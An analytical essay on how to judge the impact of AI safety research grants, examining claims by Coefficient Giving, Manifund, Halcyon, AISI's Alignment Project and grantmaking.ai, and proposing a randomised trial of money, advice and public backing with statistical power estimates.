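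Good Ventures lists a $250,000 grant to BERI in January 2019, but it was for hiring engineers to work with an AI research centre at Berkeley. Someone may have confused the two grants, although that is a guess. Coefficient may instead have made an earlier grant to the Stanford group that Berger counts as the start of MATS.

| Date | Amount | What it supported |
|---|---|---|
| Probably November 2021 | $195,000 | The start of the programme |
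| By late 2022 | $1,008,127 | Second cohort |
| November 2022 | $2,047,268 | Third cohort |
| November 2023 | $2,641,368 | The programme in general |
| May 2025 | $23,648,000 over two years | General support |

The figures for the November grants come from Good Ventures and its later entry. The 2025 figure comes from Longterm Wiki's *MATS Research*, which marks it as having failed a source check. If it is right, MATS has received at least $29 million more from the funder that made the first grant. The table leaves out some grants from 2023 and 2024. The $29 million is not evidence that the first grant impressed other donors.

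Money was clearly active here. The grant records can't show whether Coefficient's name or advice also helped.

Without Coefficient, the students could have applied to the Long-Term Future Fund, which was giving away $5–6 million a year, or to the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Either might have paid for a first cohort of five fellows. The later growth is harder to explain without Coefficient, because the 2025 grant alone provides about twice as much per year as the Long-Term Future Fund's old annual budget. The case that Coefficient's money made a difference is therefore stronger for the large later grants than for the small early grant that people often cite.

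Most of the programme's alumni work in AI safety, but such a selective programme will choose many people who were already heading there. Comparing alumni with applicants who narrowly missed a place would give a better estimate of the programme's effect.

The account also leaves out other small, early grants. Longterm Wiki lists 2,625 other grants by Coefficient across all its causes. A fairer test of early grants would report what became of every AI safety training grant of less than $300,000 made between 2019 and 2021.

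### Manifund's stake in Timaeus

Manifund gives budgets to individuals, called regrantors, who can each decide alone what to fund. In August 2023 four of them gave Timaeus its initial funding, which totalled $143,000. Timaeus later merged with Resolution, which won Coefficient's $160 million grant in July 2026. In an appeal for its 2026 regranting programme, Manifund treats the $143,000 like an investor's stake in a start-up and calculates that it has grown 53-fold to $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million budget for all its regranting to date.

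But the $160 million is what Coefficient may spend on research that Resolution has mostly not done yet, so it isn't a valuation. If all of that research failed, Manifund's stake would still be worth $7.6 million by this method.

The full sum is also not guaranteed. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing the group needs. Counting only the other $108 million would reduce Manifund's stake to about $5.1 million, slightly less than its regranting budget.

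It is also unclear how much Timaeus helped Resolution get the grant. In its announcement, Resolution argues that AI systems can now help to automate alignment research, and does not mention Timaeus. Coefficient might have given Resolution nearly as much without the merger. Open Philanthropy also funded Timaeus between Manifund's contribution and Coefficient's grant. Its *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* lists $1,557,000 for Timaeus's operating expenses, almost eleven times what Manifund gave.

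The $143,000 paid for Timaeus's first work, so money was one way the grants helped. Manifund publishes its grants, and one of the regrantors, Evan Hubinger, is a well-known alignment researcher at Anthropic, so later funders may have taken his support as an endorsement. He and the other regrantors may also have given advice. Four people backed Timaeus in the same month, which suggests the group wasn't hard to find. Without Manifund, another funder might have found it a few months later.

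Some of Manifund's smaller examples are more convincing because we know what the recipients would have done without the money. Manifund paid Rob Long $7,200 to research AI consciousness for five weeks that he would otherwise have spent applying for jobs. A year later he founded Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2 million. When the newsletter ChinaTalk had a budget of $35,000 a year, Manifund gave it $38,000, which let its founder do less paid consulting. Manifund acknowledges that its $335,000 for Apollo Research is a less exciting example, because Apollo already had $2 million from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

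The appeal describes seven successful projects, which together received about $740,000. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* counts 201 projects and $5.1 million, so these seven received about 15% of the money. Manifund picked them in retrospect, partly by asking an AI model to rank its grants. It argues that giving depends on a few big successes, which can therefore prove the programme's value.

If the grants caused the seven successes, the programme would have been worthwhile even if the other 194 projects all failed. But if 5% of new AI safety projects became prominent without any help from Manifund, about ten of the 201 would have done so anyway, which is more than the seven success stories.

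Scoring every project in a funding round is better than looking only at the successes. In Manifold's *Austin's Scores*, Austin Chen, who founded Manifund, did this for a set of forecasting projects. Three accounted for almost all the value. One of the three had looked to him like a scam when it applied, and he doubted that the investors, including himself, had been much good at picking winners.

### Halcyon's $500 million

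According to Manifund, Halcyon reports supporting 200 career transitions, as well as 30 organisations that have raised $500 million in follow-on funding. That is an average of almost $17 million per organisation, but the distribution could be very uneven. If one company had raised $300 million, the other 29 would have raised an average of about $7 million each.

The total may also combine grants to non-profits with investments in companies, since Halcyon supports both. Unlike a foundation that pays for a non-profit's work, an investor in a cybersecurity company expects a profit and may not care whether the company makes AI safer.

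Halcyon's funding probably helped through money, expertise and credibility. Some founders might never have started without Halcyon, while others would have gone ahead anyway. Halcyon could tell these cases apart by asking all 30 founders when they decided to start and what other offers they had.

The totals leave out how many of the 30 have closed and how many of the 200 people stayed in their new field. They also have no dates, so nobody can tell how long the organisations took to raise the money.

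Adding up several funders' claims would make the problem worse. Manifund estimates that Apollo raised about $20 million in 2026. Manifund, the GTR Foundation, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund all supported Apollo. If each reported the $20 million as follow-on funding, their combined total would count it four times, as $80 million.

### What funders learn when they follow up

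A funder can learn more by contacting all its grantees, but the results are less reliable when fewer of them reply. If 60 of 100 grantees reply and 48 say their project succeeded, the true success rate could be anywhere from 48% to 88%, even if everyone is honest. People whose projects failed are probably less likely to reply.

The blog Astral Codex Ten, which funds projects in many fields, ran into this problem. Many grantees had not replied when it published *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates*, and some of the replies were hard to score. For example, one grant supported a campaign to change how Seattle votes. The campaign's proposal failed, but a rival proposal that its opponents had put forward as a distraction unexpectedly passed. It is hard to say whether this counts as a success, a question the blog raises.

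*The Grant Decision Boundary*, from the Long-Term Future Fund, describes applications that the fund narrowly accepted or rejected. Donors can see from these examples what sort of project an extra dollar would pay for. But the fund fictionalised the applications to protect the applicants, so outsiders can't use them to find out what happened to the people it rejected.

Neither exercise is an independent evaluation with a comparison group. The AI Security Institute (AISI) requires a final report from everyone funded by its Alignment Project, but AISI's *How to apply* says the project's own team will check whether grantees delivered what they agreed. These checks are useful for managing a grant, but they don't show what grantees would have done without one.

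Grantees' guesses about what they would have done without a grant are unreliable. A funder could test such guesses by asking every applicant, before deciding, what they will do if rejected, and then tracking what the rejected applicants do. If 70% of them said they would abandon the project but only 40% did, the funder would know to discount similar answers from the applicants it funded.

### The Alignment Project's unfunded finalists

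The Alignment Project could support a better comparison because it helped more applicants than it funded. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports over 800 applications. AISI shortlisted 101 applicants, helped them improve their plans and budgets, and funded 60.

Each shortlisted applicant was to work with a Research Sponsor for four weeks. A panel independent of the sponsors would then assess the full proposals. This separation matters because a sponsor who has spent a month improving a proposal will probably want it to win.

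AISI's *The Alignment Project* lists grants of £50,000 to £1 million, and the average is about £450,000. Winners could also get computing and an alignment expert to discuss ideas with throughout the project. AISI planned to pay them monthly, after they had reported on their milestones, so it would also oversee their work. The 41 other finalists got up to four weeks of advice but no grant.

Comparing the 60 with the 41 would therefore estimate the combined effect of money, public backing and further advice on groups that had already received some help. It wouldn't show whether the four weeks of advice helped, because both groups received it. Comparing the 41 with the 700 or so applicants who never reached the shortlist wouldn't show this either, because AISI had already judged the 41 more promising.

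AISI's panel also presumably funded the proposals it liked best. If it kept its scores, researchers could compare projects just above and just below the funding cutoff, but there may be only about 20 on each side. Some of the 41 may have withdrawn or received money from one of the project's many other backers, which could score proposals by their own criteria.

AISI said it would open a second round of applications in the summer, but it now says on its website that it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026. It still expects to offer other academic grants. Researchers can still follow the 101 finalists, but offering grants at random would have to wait for a new programme.

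### Endorsements without money on grantmaking.ai

The website grantmaking.ai publishes requests for AI safety funding so that any donor can read them. In its first round, which closed in July 2026, it distributed $1 million from the donor Anton Makiievskyi. The three reviewers who assessed the applications included Ryan Kidd and Marcus Abramovitch, who had both helped fund Timaeus.

Manifund reports that 581 people and projects applied. The reviewers endorsed 91 and screened out 143, and 33 received grants averaging about $30,000. It is unclear whether the reviewers had endorsed all 33. According to *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai*, the organisers set aside $100,000 for the site's best commenters to give away, so a commenter could have funded an unendorsed project.

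At least 58 projects (91 − 33) had an endorsement but no grant from the round, and more did if some of the winners had no endorsement. These projects resemble the European firms with a Seal of Excellence, except that donors can read most of each application on the same site.

The 58 would make a better comparison group for the winners than all 548 unfunded applicants. But the reviewers may have funded the endorsed projects they thought strongest, or those that needed the least money. The organisers also chose to let reviewers see one another's scores, so three good scores may reflect one person's opinion. Only the winners have to publish quarterly updates, so researchers would have to collect results from everyone else.

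### A trial of advice, money and public backing

A funder planning a new round could get much better evidence by making some decisions at random. It might first accept any short applications that were clearly better than the rest, then identify 200 others it would be happy to fund. It could randomly choose 100 of these 200 applicants to work with an adviser for four weeks, then hold a separate draw among all 200 to award 100 grants. About 50 applicants would get both, 50 only advice, 50 only money and 50 neither.

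The funder has to choose the 200 applicants before anyone gets advice. Otherwise advisers might help weak ideas to qualify, and the advised applicants would start with worse projects than the rest. This means the funder can't use the improved proposals to decide whom to fund, but it could still ask all 200 for a full proposal and have a panel score them without knowing who had help. The scores would show within a few months whether the advice had improved the proposals, although advisers may only have taught applicants what panels like to read.

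To test the effect of credibility, the funder could randomly choose half of its grants to announce immediately and announce the rest six months later, if those grantees agreed not to publicise them in the meantime. Both groups would have the money, so a difference in job applications or donor enquiries during those months would come from the announcement. The funder could also randomise the timing of public endorsements for good applicants who didn't win a grant. Everyone would get the publicity eventually, which makes the delay easier to accept.

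The researchers should pre-register the study before the draws by publishing which outcomes they will measure and how they will analyse them. Otherwise they could measure papers, citations, hiring and funding, and then emphasise whichever looked best.

The main outcome should be research quality. Two and three years later, every applicant, funded or not, could submit up to three pieces of work and receive a small payment for their time. An assistant would remove names and acknowledgements of funding, and three researchers unconnected to the round would rate each piece for rigour and importance. A project that produced nothing should get the lowest score, because dropping it would leave only the survivors in the comparison, as in the study of scientists who narrowly missed an NIH grant.

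In a small field, raters will recognise some of the work anyway. The researchers could ask them to guess which projects had grants. If the guesses are much better than chance, the ratings may partly reflect the funder's reputation.

The study should also record follow-on funding from other funders. It should leave out renewals by the original funder, since they don't show that a grant helped persuade others to give. The reviewers' original scores are worth keeping too. If applicants with higher scores do better work within each of the four groups, the reviewers can recognise promising projects, and some of the success of ordinary grantees comes from how they were chosen rather than from the grants.

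### How small an effect a study could find

Statisticians often design a study to have 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting an effect of a given size if it exists. With a 5% threshold for significance, the smallest such effect is

2.8 × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂),

where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two groups. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, which comes from the 5% threshold, and 0.84, which comes from the 80% power. The result is in standard deviations, a measure of how much projects differ from one another. For the Alignment Project's 60 winners and 41 other finalists, it is 2.8 × √(1/60 + 1/41) = 0.57.

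That is a large effect. If project quality followed a bell curve, the average funded project would have to be better than about 72% of the unfunded ones. If the true effect were 0.3, the study would have only a 32% chance of detecting it. A positive estimate would have to be at least 0.40 to be significant, so any significant positive estimate would overstate the true effect by a third or more.

| Comparison | Group sizes | Smallest effect with 80% power |
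|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project: winners and other finalists | 60 and 41 | 0.57 |
| grantmaking.ai: winners and endorsed projects without grants, if all winners were endorsed | 33 and 58 | 0.61 |
| Those two comparisons averaged | 93 and 99 | 0.42 |
| Twenty projects on each side of a funding line | 20 and 20 | 0.89 |
| New trial: effect of money | 100 and 100 | 0.40 |
| New trial: complementarity of money and advice | Four groups of 50 | 0.79 |
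| Eight rounds like the Alignment Project | 480 and 328 | 0.20 |

These figures hold only if support was assigned at random, which it was not in the two existing rounds. Even a clear difference between the 60 and the 41 could just mean that AISI's panel chose well.

Adjusting the results for reviewers' scores could help a little. If the scores have a correlation of 0.5 with the quality of the later research, the smallest detectable effect for the Alignment Project falls from 0.57 to 0.49. If reviewers predict success as poorly as they seem to have done at New Zealand's Marsden Fund, this figure hardly changes.

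It would also be hard to tell from the new trial whether money and advice are complementary, since the trial could reliably detect only an effect of 0.79 or larger. It could still show whether money makes a fairly large difference on average. Its cost would depend on grant size, since 100 grants would cost about $3 million at grantmaking.ai's average and £45 million at the Alignment Project's.

Rare successes are even harder to study. If a grant tripled the chance of a major breakthrough from 5% to 15%, a study of 60 winners and 41 other finalists would detect the difference only about a third of the time.

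### Combining rounds

Researchers could address this by pooling several grant rounds. They would need to compare applicants within each round first and then average the differences, because otherwise a round with strong applicants and many grants would make funding look more effective than it is. They would also need to measure the same outcomes and use the same raters for every round.

A study could pool many grant rounds. The AI Safety Fund, which leading AI developers and philanthropists set up in 2023, chose one set of grantees from over 100 proposals, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Another small programme, the Corrigibility Research Fund, gave $132,000 to eight of more than 100 applicants in its first round.

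The Alignment Project's average grant is roughly 20 times as large as grantmaking.ai's. An Alignment Project grant can pay a team for a year or more, while a grantmaking.ai grant might support one person for a few months. Averaging their effects would give a more precise estimate, but it wouldn't describe either kind of grant, so it would be better to pool rounds with similar grants.

Confidentiality makes pooling harder. Most applications to grantmaking.ai are public, so anyone could start following them now. The unfunded Alignment Project finalists have not agreed to have their names published, and there are only 41 of them, so even anonymous details might identify someone. A grantmaker answering questions about an earlier funding round suggested a checkbox for applicants willing to have their application shared even if they don't get a grant.

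Funders could use the application form to ask permission to share records with independent researchers, who would publish only results for whole groups. They should ask before the funding decision, because if researchers wait three years to ask, unsuccessful applicants who later did well may be the most willing to take part, which would make the grants look less useful than they were. Some safety research is too sensitive to show to ordinary raters, so a few projects would need raters with security clearance.

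### Other funders and slow results

If 40% of a study's unfunded applicants get equivalent money elsewhere, a true effect of 0.5 standard deviations will look like 0.3. Researchers therefore need to record all the money each group receives, not just money from the funder they are studying.

This is already a problem for grantmaking.ai. Lightcone Commons imports its applications, so many of the 58 endorsed projects could soon have grants. Those grants would spoil the comparison group in a study of money, but they are part of the result in a study of credibility, because the endorsement may have helped the projects win them. Advice can also spread between groups. An applicant who learns from an adviser how to plan an experiment may tell a friend in the group without an adviser, which would make the advice look less useful than it is.

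A trial would also take a long time, because the effects of funding can take years to appear. Timaeus joined an organisation with a $160 million grant almost three years after first being funded, and the extra output of Howard Hughes investigators took four or five years to appear. A trial that began in 2027 and followed applicants for three years would finish in 2030. If transformative AI is only a few years away, that may be too late to help funders.

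The researchers could publish results as they arrive, starting with the scores of the full proposals and then follow-on funding after a year. But early results are useful only if they predict later ones. Researchers could check this cheaply using Manifund's grants. They could rate what each project funded in 2023 had produced after a year, without looking at later work, and then see how well the ratings predict which projects have done valuable work since. They would also find out what happened to the projects that Manifund's appeal leaves out.
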